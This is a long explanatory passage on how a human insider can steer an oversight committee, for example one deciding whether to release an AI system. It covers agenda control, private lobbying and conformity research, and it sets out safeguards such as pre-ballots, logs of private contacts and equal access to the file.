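Members who saw this coming might try to refuse the first offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agenda setter who faces voters with that foresight, makes one proposal after another and can't commit to future proposals. The setter still gets her favourite outcome, whatever the fallback was at the start. A member who refuses the first offer knows that another proposal will follow and may leave her out.

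The result holds when there are many ways to make a majority slightly better off at someone else's expense, as in dividing a budget or settling several issues at once. It doesn't apply to the hospital example, where no proposal can beat a fallback of four. A good fallback therefore protects a committee that is deciding a single quantity, but it may not protect one that is negotiating a package when one person drafts every version.

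### Why members side with the chair

Many committees give the chair only a small formal advantage, such as the power to break ties. In theory, this advantage can even hurt the chair, a result political scientists call the paradox of the chairman's vote. Suppose the engineer chairs the three-member panel with the voting cycle. All three members vote at once, each for one of the three options, and the engineer's choice wins if they all differ. The engineer votes for release, and the specialist votes for delay. If the lawyer votes for limits, release wins the tie, and release is the lawyer's last choice. The lawyer therefore votes for delay, so delay wins, which is the engineer's last choice.

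In *Where Power Resides in Committees*, Granic and Wagner (2018) tested the paradox with 96 students in Konstanz and 120 in Vienna. They used the same pattern of preferences and paid the students cash according to which option won. The chair's favourite would never have won if everyone had voted as the theory predicts, but it won 56% of the votes in the first experiment and 48% in the second.

Most of these wins came from another member voting for the chair's favourite rather than from breaking ties. This happened in 79% of wins in the first experiment and 58% in the second. The supporter was usually the member in the specialist's position, whose second choice was the chair's favourite. These members sided with the chair in 43% of votes in the first experiment and 28% in the second, even though the chair could not talk to them, reward them or punish them. In the first experiment, siding with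 the chair cost them about €4 in expected earnings compared with voting for their own favourite.

In the first experiment, some chairs earned the position by doing well in a word-coding task, and others got it by chance. In the first round, members in the specialist's position were 36 percentage points more likely to support a chair who had earned the position than one who got it by chance, but the difference had vanished by the fourth round. Calling the role "chair" instead of a neutral name made no detectable difference. Some of the support probably came from confusion about how to vote, and in the second experiment the support declined as people gained experience. But an oversight committee may face a given kind of decision only once, so its members may never get that experience.

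A chair can also gain from choosing which item comes first. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020), committees of three voted on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Purely selfish members would reject all three. But a member whose own proposal comes later may support an earlier one, hoping its beneficiary will return the favour.

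When a chair chose the order and all votes were visible, members voted for the first proposal 75% of the time, even though it lost them points, the second 51% and the third 28%. When members could see only the result of each vote, the figures were 45%, 32% and 20%. Chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of cases. Members whose proposals came last sometimes withheld their support, mostly when votes were secret, but too rarely to make going first unprofitable for the chair. Chairs were also more likely than other members to return favours when votes were secret, which may have softened any resentment.

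Trading votes benefited these groups because every proposal that passed added two points overall. Vote trading is more dangerous on an oversight committee, where a member may approve a risky project because its sponsor will support her own project an hour later.

### When the order no longer matters

If one option beats every other in a two-way vote, no order of pairwise votes can defeat it as long as members vote for what they prefer in each pair. However, Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that the existence of such an option also helps outsiders who press a committee to adopt their favourite policy.

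Suppose a hospital panel chooses a diagnostic tool each year and learns only about the tool it tries. Left alone, it would choose tool B in the first year and tool A in the next two. Pressing the panel to adopt A in the first year could backfire on A's maker. If A performed badly, the panel might move on to C and then D, and A would be used for one year instead of two.

But suppose that each year one tool beats all the others. In the first year that tool was B. The panel has learned nothing new about B, C or D, so B still beats C and D in the second year, and the panel must choose A or B. If it chooses A, the maker has its two years. If it chooses B, the panel will have tried A and B once each, just as it would have without the pressure, so it chooses A in the third year. The maker gets at least two years of use either way and loses nothing by pressing early.

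Anesi and Yu conclude that no policy-making system of this kind can be entirely immune to manipulation. Their theorem is about whether pressure can backfire, not how much damage each kind of manipulation does, so it doesn't justify leaving the agenda to an insider. It does mean that even a committee with a well-designed agenda has to watch who is lobbying its members.

### Who may add an option

The most useful protection is to let any member put another option to a vote. In the five-member example, a motion to approve the release with limits would beat the full release. In the hospital example, a proposal for four hospitals would beat the company's eight. Experiments by Morris Fiorina and Plott suggest that committees often find such options when the rules let them. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) compared several theories with the choices of committees whose members had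 fairly fixed preferences. The majority-rule equilibrium, an option that no other can beat, predicted those choices best.

The right to add options does little good if members first see the insider's proposal at the meeting. They need time to draft an alternative and access to staff who can tell them whether it would work. The right to reopen a decision is also useful only if members other than the insider can make the next proposal. Otherwise he can keep reopening the decision until he wins a majority, as the finance director did.

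A committee can check whether the order of votes will matter by having each member privately rank all the options before the first vote. The secretary then counts how many members prefer each option to each of the others, which takes six comparisons for four options. If one option beats all the rest, it is the majority choice. If the count shows a cycle, the order would decide the result, and members can look for a better option or draw lots for the order. Members can still misreport their rankings, but the agenda setter has less influence over a private ranking than over a series of votes he designed.

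### What happens without a decision

The committee should settle the fallback, which applies if no proposal passes, before it knows what the insider will propose. For an AI system already in limited use, a sensible fallback may be to continue that use under the same conditions. Members can then say no without shutting the system down, so they have less reason to accept an excessive proposal. A rule that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects in time is much riskier, because the insider doesn't need a majority. An absent member or an overloaded agenda may be enough to let the release through.

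Someone without a stake in the outcome should set the deadline. If the insider cites an outside deadline, such as a competitor's launch or an expiring contract, members should ask for the document that sets the date and find out what a two-week delay would do. They could also give any two members the right to postpone a decision once. That would let opponents delay a good proposal, but only briefly, and would make an invented deadline much less useful.

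### Recognising a controlled agenda

A missing middle option is often the easiest sign to notice. If several members talk about a smaller trial or a restricted release, but the committee votes only on full approval and rejection, someone should ask who wrote the question. Members should also be wary of an early vote that looks procedural, especially if it removes an option that is many members' second choice.

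Another sign is that the insider's account of what happens if a proposal is rejected differs from the committee's rules. For example, he may say that a rejection will end the project when the rules let him return with a revised plan next month. Members should read the rule aloud before they vote.

After the last vote, the chair can ask for a show of hands between the winning option and each discarded option. If a majority prefers a discarded option, the order or wording of the questions probably affected the result. This doesn't prove that anyone intended it, because in a voting cycle some discarded option will always beat the winner, but it is a good reason to find out who chose the order and whether that person knew the members' preferences beforehand.

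## Private lobbying of members before the meeting

Private lobbying means persuading members separately, out of sight of the full committee. An insider who sets the agenda needs to know how members will vote. The easiest way to find out is to ask them one at a time, and those conversations can also change their votes. He may use the same documents and arguments as he would in the meeting, but in private he can decide who examines the evidence and who only hears that a colleague found it convincing.

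### When members read the file

*Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) works out how the sponsor of a proposal should approach a committee whose members must spend effort to study the evidence. The evidence in the model is complete and honest, unlike evidence from selective testing. A member who studies it learns for certain whether the proposal is good or bad by her own standard, which may be patient safety for one member and cost for another.

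If the committee approves the proposal, she gains G if it is good for her and loses L if it is bad. If the committee rejects it, she gets zero. Studying the file takes time and effort, which reduces her payoff by c. Before studying it, she thinks the proposal is good for her with probability p.

If she approves without reading, she can expect pG − (1 − p)L, which is at least zero when p is at least L/(G + L). If she reads the file, she will approve only a proposal that is good for her, so she can expect pG − c. This is better than rejecting the proposal unread when p is above c/G. Compared with approving unread, reading avoids an average loss of (1 − p)L. When p is above 1 − c/L, that loss is smaller than c, the burden of reading, so she approves without reading.

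Suppose that G and L are both 1 and c is 0.2. The three thresholds are then 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Her chance of benefiting | If she has the file | If she doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Rejects the proposal unread | Rejects |
| 20% to 50% | Reads the file, then decides | Rejects |
| 50% to 80% | Reads the file, then decides | Approves |
| Above 80% | Approves the proposal unread | Approves |

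Only members between 20% and 80% are open to evidence. A member at 60% would prefer to read the file, because her expected payoff is 0.4 if she reads it and 0.2 if she approves the proposal unread. But if the insider needs only her approval, his best strategy is to withhold the file and ask her to approve right away. She would then be certain to approve, whereas if she read the file, she would reject the proposal 40% of the time.

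### Winning one member first

Suppose a panel has two members and both must approve a proposal. The friendlier member has a 60% chance of benefiting from it, the sceptic has a 40% chance, and there is a 35% chance that both benefit. The sceptic won't approve the proposal without reading the file, because her chance of benefiting is below 50%. But the insider can give the file to the friendlier member alone and wait for her answer. If she supports the proposal, the sceptic learns that it benefits her colleague and raises the estimate of her own chance to 0.35/0.6, or 58%. She then approves without reading the file.

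Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade: the insider wins one member first so that her support persuades the next. Its effect appears when the same panel considers 100 such proposals:

| Who reads the file | Proposals approved | Approved but bad for the friendlier member | Approved but bad for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier member only | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| Sceptic only | 40 | 5 | 0 |
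| Both | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The cascade gets the insider 60 approvals instead of 35, and the 25 extra approvals all harm the sceptic. Nobody has lied to her, and her choice is reasonable, since 35 good outcomes and 25 bad ones are better for her than rejecting everything. But once her colleague has endorsed a proposal, she would do better still to read the file herself, which would be worth 0.38 to her on average, compared with 0.17 for approving it unread.

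Caillaud and Tirole point out that a member who knows a proposal is good for her wants it to pass as much as the insider does. She therefore has no reason to share the evidence with a sceptical colleague, who might read it and turn the proposal down.

A cascade works only if members' interests overlap. If the sceptic could infer nothing about her own benefit from the friendlier member's, she would still put her chance of benefiting at 40%, and the insider would have to let her read the file. The friendlier member must also have some doubt at first. If she had a 90% chance of benefiting, she would give her support without reading the file, and the sceptic would learn nothing from it. The insider would again have to convince the sceptic directly, and his chance of approval would fall from 60% to 40%. An insider may therefore gain more from a colleague known for caution than from a loyal supporter.

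Adding a second member to a panel can make approval more likely, even when either member can veto a proposal. Suppose that half the people who might serve have a 30% chance of benefiting from a proposal and would read the file, while the rest have an 18% chance and would reject the proposal without reading it. One person chosen at random and deciding alone would approve 15% of proposals on average. A panel of two chosen the same way includes at least one reader 75% of the time. If a reader's support is enough to convince her colleague, the panel approves 22.5% of proposals.

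### Which member to convince

Most committees decide by majority, and the best member to lobby is then often not the one with the deciding vote. Suppose that five members have a 90%, 70%, 40%, 30% and 10% chance of benefiting from a proposal, with the same gains and costs as before, and that any proposal that benefits one member also benefits every member with a higher chance. The insider needs three votes, so he needs the third member, who won't approve the proposal without reading the file. If he gives it to her, the proposal passes 40% of the time.

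He does better by giving the file to the second member. When she supports the proposal, the third member raises her estimate to 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and votes for it, as does the first member. The proposal now passes 70% of the time, by three votes to two. In 30 of every 100 cases, the committee approves something that is bad for three of its five members.

Caillaud and Tirole call the second member the "informational pivot". She is the friendliest member who would read the file and whose support would convince the member with the deciding vote. The first member is friendlier, but she is so sure of the proposal that she wouldn't read the file.

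### Keeping members unsure who has checked

The insider can do better still if members don't know which of them has read the file. Suppose that two members must both approve a proposal, and each has a 40% chance of benefiting from it, which rises to 75% if the other benefits. If the insider always gives the file to one of them, the proposal passes 40% of the time. It passes more often if he secretly gives the file to the first member a third of the time, to the second a third of the time, and otherwise to nobody.

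Out of 300 proposals, each member doesn't have the file for 200. Her colleague has read the file for 100 of these and supports 40, of which 30 are good for her and 10 are bad. Nobody has read the file for the other 100, of which 40 are good for her and 60 are bad. If she always approves when she doesn't have the file, she ends up with 70 good proposals and 70 bad ones, which is no worse for her than rejecting. If both members do this, the insider gets 180 of the 300 proposals approved, or 60%.

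A real insider doesn't need to draw lots and may only have to tell each member that others on the committee are looking at the proposal closely. But the scheme fails as soon as members talk to each other about the file before the vote, as Caillaud and Tirole acknowledge. Two members who discover that neither has read it will both reject the proposal. Such a conversation doesn't stop an ordinary cascade, because in that case the first member has read the file and does support the proposal.

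### Honest advice with too large an audience

Private contact can lead to worse decisions even when nobody is biased. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, ran an experiment at the University of Hamburg in which 189 people voted in groups of nine. In each group, five experts each received a private clue that was right 60% of the time, and the other four members received none. Everyone earned money when the group chose correctly, so the experts had no reason to mislead anyone.

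In some rounds of the experiment, four experts each advised a different uninformed member, and in others a single expert advised all four. If the four all follow that single expert, he controls five of the nine votes and the group is right 60% of the time, compared with 68% if they abstain and leave the decision to the five experts.

The uninformed members partly recognised the problem. They followed the advice they received 80% of the time when each had a different adviser, but only 52% when they all had the same one. This caution was justified, because if three of them follow the shared adviser, the fourth can decide the vote only when all the other experts disagree with the adviser, who is then probably wrong. The advisers were also more cautious with a larger audience, withholding their recommendation 35% of the time when they advised four members and 14% when they advised one.

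Despite this caution, groups were slightly less accurate when one expert advised everybody. Judged by the clues the experts held, these groups had a 61% chance of being right, compared with 64% in the other arrangements, including one with no advice at all. On one of the two measures of accuracy, the difference could have been due to chance.

A second experiment with biased advisers gave a clearer result. Here three experts had clues that were right 80% of the time, and four computer-controlled partisans, two on each side, always recommended and voted for their own option. The four uninformed members couldn't tell whether their adviser was an expert or a partisan. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2015) gave the results in an earlier version of the paper:

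| Who gives advice | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% |
| Four advisers with one listener each | 81% |
| One adviser with three listeners, another with one | 77% |
| One adviser with four listeners | 73% |

The unequal audiences caused the harm, since balanced advice did no damage. Buechel and Mechtenberg also proved that if every expert can speak to every uninformed member, the group can make full use of the experts' clues, because each member can follow the majority of the experts. An oversight committee can get the same advantage by having its advisers speak in the meeting.

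### Whether an insider should prefer private contact

Not all theory favours private lobbying. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, proves that a biased persuader does at least as well in public as in private, and that combining the two doesn't improve his result. Wang's persuader resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who designs a test and can't hide the outcome. All members see the same result when he persuades them in public, whereas each sees a separate result from the same kind of test when he persuades them in private.

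The slanted test from the section on briefing passes all 30 good proposals and three-sevenths of the 70 bad ones. If five members see one public result, 30 bad proposals get through. If each member sees the result of her own private test and votes accordingly, a bad proposal must pass at least three of the five tests, and only about 26 get through. The members in Wang's model also consider what their colleagues' votes reveal, which makes them even harder to steer.

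The two theories lead to different conclusions because private contact works differently in each. In Wang's model, each member gets her own evidence and can examine it without effort. In Caillaud and Tirole's, one member gets the evidence and the rest get only her conclusion. Private contact helps the insider when it leaves some members dependent on a colleague, and hurts him when it gives them all an independent look at the facts.

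Real lobbying is usually closer to Caillaud and Tirole's version, since part-time members have little time to read and insiders rarely commission a new study for each of them. A company that let each member visit a different hospital and question whomever she liked would be closer to Wang's. Even then, members wouldn't always gain, because in Wang's model the benefit depends on how the deciding voter's preferences compare with her colleagues'.

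Both theories leave out a cruder advantage of talking in private. An insider can tell the physician that the statistician is happy with the data, and tell the statistician that the physician is happy with the side effects, when neither has said so. In a meeting, either could correct him. Caillaud and Tirole also left open what happens when an opponent of the proposal lobbies members too, which could reduce the insider's advantage.

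### Members who think they are alone in their doubts

In the mid-1990s, a Denver public health group wanted the city to legalise needle exchange for drug users. When the city council refused, one outspoken member of the group's board argued that the group should run an exchange illegally. The other eight were uncomfortable with this but didn't say so during months of meetings about how to do it. The vice president, Mary Seawell, later told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she hadn't thought anyone else felt as she did. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her. The conflict that followed began the group's collapse.

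Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members privately object to a plan but each believes that the others support it. This gives an insider who lobbies privately an advantage that neither theory includes. If he hears the same doubt from eight members, only he knows that they all share it. He can then answer each of them separately, and none of them learns that the other seven have the same doubt.

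In *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) looked for the same pattern in companies by surveying outside directors, who aren't part of management, at more than 200 midsized American public companies. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if their colleagues weren't voicing any. The other directors then stayed quiet too, and the company persisted with a poor strategy.

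The problem was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships with each other and differed in gender, education and career. Committees that recruit a mixed group of strangers to get independent views may therefore be especially prone to it. The finding also conflicts with the common belief that close-knit groups are more likely to suppress dissent. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Westphal, Bednar and the social psychologist Benoît Monin say that social ties can make members either more or less willing to express doubts, and that researchers don't yet know when each happens.

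*Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2010) cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position. One of the main reasons was fear of looking incompetent or uninformed to their peers. The paper also describes an outside director who criticised the chief executive's press releases at a board meeting. The company then left the director out of its proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. The director later advised others not to question the president without being sure of support from others on the board. A director can only be sure of that support by talking to colleagues first.

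None of this measures private lobbying itself. There is little field evidence on what happens when an insider lobbies committee members one at a time, because private conversations leave few records and it is hard to know how the same members would have voted without them. The case for worrying about such lobbying rests mainly on theory, laboratory experiments and studies of silence on boards, along with disputed accounts such as the lobbying alleged at OpenAI, which a later section examines.

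### Banning or logging separate contact

A committee could bar the insider from talking to members separately. This would prevent a cascade from starting in private, but it could leave members worse informed. Caillaud and Tirole show that members never gain on average from cutting the insider off from one of them if all members have the same chance of benefiting, or if a good proposal helps them more than a bad one hurts them. In the model, the insider is their only source of evidence, so they want more contact with him.

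In oversight, however, a bad approval often does more harm than a good one does good. Members may then do better on average if a sceptic reads the file instead of a colleague who is more favourable to the proposal. A committee that has time for only one member to study the evidence should therefore choose that member itself, and should usually choose a sceptic.

A ban on private contact can also block honest warnings. A strict ban would forbid an engineer from phoning a panel member to say that the company abandoned a safety test, and she may never say it in front of her employer. The rule should therefore apply to people who want the proposal approved, and leave staff a confidential way to raise concerns.

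Members need informal advice from outside as well. Larcker, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *When Directors Need Direction*, surveyed 79 corporate directors and found that 86% consult unpaid advisers, typically three to five people they have known for years, most often directors of unconnected companies. Larcker and colleagues warn that a stable circle of advisers can reinforce what a director already believes and leak confidential information. But on a committee without staff, these advisers may be the only experts a member can ask who don't depend on the insider. A contact rule should allow this advice but forbid the insider to lobby members through their advisers.

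A log of contacts is less restrictive than a ban. After each conversation, the member and the insider separately write down the date, who asked for it, what documents changed hands and anything the insider said about other members' views. Everyone on the committee sees the entries before the vote and would learn, for example, if the insider had spent three hours with one member and ten minutes with each of the others, or had told two members different things. However, a log depends on people recording their conversations honestly. None of the studies in this section tested one, so the case for it rests on practical reasoning.

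### Giving every member the same access

Equal access is the most direct check on the cascade. Any document or answer that the insider gives to one member must go to all members, early enough for them to read it. In the two-member example, the sceptic would then read the file and approve only proposals that are good for her.

Even with equal access to the file, some members may not read it. If the friendlier member knows that the sceptic is studying it, her best choice is to save the effort and approve without reading. The panel then approves 40 proposals out of 100, of which five are bad for her. This is still much better than the cascade, in which 25 approved proposals are bad for the sceptic.

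The insider can defeat the rule by sending more material than anybody can read. Caillaud and Tirole note that a sponsor who has to share information can overload members with it or explain it carelessly. The committee can limit the length of the main file, divide the supporting documents among members and postpone the vote if important material arrives late.

### Meeting without the insider

Members also need a chance to talk to each other without the insider. Since 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required listed companies to hold regular sessions of their outside directors with no managers present. Malenko argues that this makes it much easier for directors to speak, because a chief executive can't take a required session as a sign of distrust, as he or she could if the directors had asked for it.

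The requirement followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose board was named in 2000 as one of the five best in the United States. A US Senate report found that Enron's directors had "very little interaction or communication" outside board meetings. Private contact between members therefore differs from private contact with the insider, and a rule that discouraged both would make members easier to isolate.

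In Malenko's model, some reluctance to dissent can improve decisions if directors can talk beforehand without too much effort. A director who expects to vote with the majority has a strong reason to convince her colleagues before the vote. If preparing and presenting her case takes too much time, she stays silent and votes with them anyway.

A members-only session could begin with each member saying whether she has read the file and what the insider told her in private. This would reveal whether nobody has checked the proposal, and any false claims about what other members think. To bring out doubts, Westphal suggests having members write down the pros and cons anonymously for the leader to read aloud, so that nobody has to be the first to object.

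The session won't stop a cascade that began with a member who read the file and was honestly convinced, because she will sincerely tell her colleagues that the evidence persuaded her. They still need to see the file themselves. With the insider out of the room, members may also talk each other into a factual mistake that the insider could have easily corrected. The chair should therefore list the remaining factual questions and put them to the insider when the full meeting resumes, so that everyone hears the same answers.

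## Why members go along with the group in discussion

An insider who has won over two colleagues before the meeting can use their support to sway other members as well as to gain their votes. If the three speak first, the committee looks united to the next member. Many people in that position conform, stating the group's view instead of their own.

### One person against a unanimous group

The classic evidence comes from the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later borrowed. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes seven to nine male students in a classroom saying aloud, in seating order, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three-quarters of an inch.

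All but one of the students were working for the experimenter. The real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others before he answered. Everyone gave the right answer in the first two rounds. In the third, the others all chose the same wrong line, and they agreed on a wrong line in 12 of the 18 rounds overall.

People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, while some did almost every time. In interviews afterwards, some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the group was following the first speaker but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, so a committee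 can't rule out conformity by asking members whether they felt any pressure.

Asch also varied the number of opponents. Participants made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger groups, of up to 15, had about the same effect as three.

These figures can illustrate how much early supporters help an insider. Suppose that a committee of seven decides by majority, and that everyone except the insider and his early supporters privately opposes the proposal. The supporters speak first, and each member votes the way he or she spoke. Suppose too that each opponent yields at Asch's rates if nobody has objected yet, and holds firm if somebody has.

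| Who speaks for the proposal first | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| The insider alone | 0.2% |
| The insider and one colleague | 4% |
| The insider and two colleagues | 32% |

If two colleagues already support the insider, he needs one more member to yield, a 31.8% chance. With one colleague he needs two members to yield in a row, a chance of about 4.3% (0.136 × 0.318), and alone he needs three. Real proposals are harder to judge than lines, so the exact percentages mean little, but the second colleague raises his chances far more than the first.

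The assumption that one objection frees other members to disagree is mostly right. Asch's participants made a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly, as the next section discusses. They lost some or all of this benefit when they lost the ally. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment. A sceptic who changes sides during a meeting may therefore discourage the remaining doubters more than one who has to leave early.

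### Replications, money and the size of the majority

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a replication with 210 participants at the University of Bern, each of whom sat with five accomplices. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina with a rate of 35.4%. An earlier review that Franzen and Mader cite found an average of 25% across 44 close replications.

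Franzen and Mader then asked the same participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said they shouldn't. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Nobody answered these questions alone, so the gap combines the effects of pressure in both directions. Pressure in one direction moved people by about 19 points on average, which is still a large effect for strangers who gave no arguments.

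Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict who conformed, so a committee probably can't protect itself just by recruiting clever and confident people. Higher stakes may not help either. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a cash prize for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. The hard task is more relevant to an oversight committee, since most questions that reach one are important and hard, but the study had only 90 participants and other research on incentives conflicts.

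In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) combined 125 studies that used Asch's line task. When people answered publicly, majorities of three to seven had similar effects, which supports Asch's view that enlarging the majority beyond three adds little. The steep rise in conformity as the majority grows to three is less certain, because only one of the face-to-face studies with public answers used exactly two opponents, and Asch's own reports disagree about how large some of his groups were.

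Bond also found that conformity was not clearly lower when people answered in private. But only 15 of the studies had private answers, and they differed from the rest in other ways. Experiments that directly compare public and private answers are a better guide. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed somewhat less when they were out of sight, and Bond cites a 1985 experiment in which the size of the majority mattered more when answers were public. Privacy therefore probably reduces conformity somewhat.

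A majority has less influence when its members don't seem independent. In a 1977 experiment by Wilder, which Bond describes, people had less influence when participants saw them as a discussion group than when participants saw the same number as separate individuals. This gives a committee another reason to log private contacts. If members know that the insider briefed all three supporters, they can treat the three opinions as closer to one.

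### Experts who see other experts' scores

Asch's participants were students judging the lengths of lines among strangers. They had nothing at stake and couldn't ask the others for their reasons. Committee members can ask, and they have expertise and a reputation to protect, so they may be more independent. But they also deal with questions that have no obvious answer, where it is often sensible to trust a colleague. Asch's experiments can't show which of these differences matters more, so the best evidence comes from studies of experts doing their own work.

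In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to score 47 research proposals from 1 to 8. After giving a score, most reviewers saw a range, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and always set them above or below the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then keep or change their score.

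Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own score in 47% of reviews. In a control group, where reviewers saw only their own score again, nobody changed their score. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores. Most were by a single point, but that can be enough to decide a close competition. If the revised scores had counted, only two of six winning proposals would still have won.

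The reviewers were anonymous, so they had no reason to fear disapproval. They appear to have treated the scores as evidence, which was reasonable because they couldn't have known the scores were fake. Teplitskiy similarly said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* that it's generally good to take other opinions into account.

The most cited 10% of reviewers changed their scores 24 percentage points less often than the others, and women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men, even after the researchers controlled for seniority and self-rated expertise. If one member rarely changes her view and the others move towards it, the committee ends up close to that view, and an eminent insider would have this advantage.

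Reviewers were also more willing to lower a score than to raise one. They lowered very high scores 64% of the time and raised very low ones 24% of the time. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, in which 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals competing for $250,000. Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones. Written explanations from the second experiment may help explain the difference, because reviewers who saw lower scores wrote more about the proposal itself, especially its weaknesses.

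Experts seem more likely to re-examine a file after hearing criticism than after hearing praise. This favours caution, which may suit a safety panel, but only if members hear the criticism. An insider who wants approval therefore has good reason to withhold a critic's view until the others have committed themselves. Swaying the committee is easier for an insider who wants a rejection, perhaps of a rival's project.

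This matters most for borderline proposals. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews experiments in working peer-review systems and concludes that reviewers are more reliable at filtering out poor submissions than at ranking acceptable ones. A one-point shift may decide a close case, though it won't save a hopeless proposal.

### How chairs handle a dispute with the chief executive

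Score experiments leave out the chair, who can make disagreement easier or harder. For *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues filmed seven board meetings at five Australian financial institutions and interviewed 39 of the outside directors. In the meetings, they found 16 substantial disagreements with the chief executive, which lasted eight minutes on average.

On three of the boards, the chair asked for directors' views, summarised them and at first held back his or her own. When one of these boards disagreed with its chief executive's choice of consultant, every director took part, and they reached an agreement after 24 minutes. On a fourth board, the chair interrupted people and argued with the chief executive about poor financial results. The directors argued among themselves for nearly half an hour, two withdrew from the discussion, and the board decided nothing. A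 chair has to do more than keep quiet, however. On the fifth board, the chair mostly stayed silent, and directors there also stopped questioning the chief executive.

Veltrop and colleagues surveyed 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. Directors rated how much their chair invited views and how often they themselves disagreed with the chief executive. Chief executives rated how closely each director monitored management. Where chairs did little to invite views, directors who disagreed more often were rated as monitoring less closely. This link was weaker where chairs invited views more, apparently because directors there felt safer speaking up.

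The survey can't show cause and effect, and the boards in it had volunteered. Chief executives and directors may have seen the same disputes differently, and more monitoring doesn't always lead to better decisions. But the films and the survey suggest the same conclusion, and asking each member for a view takes a chair almost no effort.

### Writing down a judgment before the debate

In a pre-ballot, each member privately writes down a judgment before the discussion. Deutsch and Gerard tried something similar in an experiment with students. Those who wrote down their own answers before learning the others' conformed far less often than those who did not.

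The best test with experts is *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020). It covered 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The reviewers had already submitted written reviews and could read each other's, much as if a committee had read out its pre-ballots. The researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion for about half the papers, and the most critical reviewer to open it for the rest.

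This changed who spoke first but had no clear effect on the result. The conference accepted 21% of the papers for which favourable reviewers had been asked to start and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers' scores moved closer together in both groups, but the average hardly changed.

Written reviews may have limited the first speaker's influence on these discussions. The trial can't confirm this because it had no comparison group without written reviews. People who type messages over several days may also be less open to pressure than people in a room.

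A possible drawback is that members will defend what they wrote, even after hearing a good answer. Conitzer (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested this by giving some reviewers a flawed version of a paper and later a corrected one. Their first scores were lower than those of reviewers who saw only the corrected version, but their revised scores were not significantly different. Reviewers can apparently revise a written score when the facts change, at least if they don't have to back down in front of colleagues.

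Reading out the votes straight away has drawbacks too. In the study by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt described earlier, groups did much better when they exchanged facts before anyone named a favourite. A count of six to one would also put the lone dissenter in the same position as Asch's participant. The secretary could therefore collect the pre-ballots and first read out the facts and concerns in them, without names. Members would discuss those before hearing the count.

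### Having the chair and the insider speak last

The usual reason to have powerful people speak last is that others can't defer to an opinion they haven't heard. The three effective chairs in the Australian study held back their own views at first, but they also did several other useful things. None of these studies tested speaking last by itself, and the ICML trial suggests that speaking order matters less once everybody has written a judgment. The rule is therefore most useful for a committee that has skipped the pre-ballot.

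Older research suggests watching who makes the first concrete proposal. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1987 study by McGuire and colleagues in which the first proposed solution predicted the group's decision better than members' earlier private opinions did. But the people who proposed first had chosen to do so, and may have prevailed because they were forceful. In a partly randomised 1992 study by Weisband, people who made the first proposal after some general discussion did influence the group. An insider who waits his turn can therefore still have an effect if he then drafts the motion.

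A committee needs the insider's facts before it can discuss anything. The chair can have the insider answer factual questions at the start and give a recommendation only after the members have spoken. Members should then have a chance to reply, so that the insider doesn't get the last word.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces some or all of the open discussion with written rounds. Members answer a set of questions privately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and members revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much, and the facilitator reports the middle answer and how much the answers vary.

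Nobody in a Delphi round knows which view belongs to the chair, so members have less reason to fear disapproval and can't defer to rank. But they can still follow the majority because they think it is right. In a process very like one Delphi round, the medical-school reviewers gave a private score, saw an anonymous summary and had a chance to revise. They changed nearly half of the reviews in response to invented numbers.

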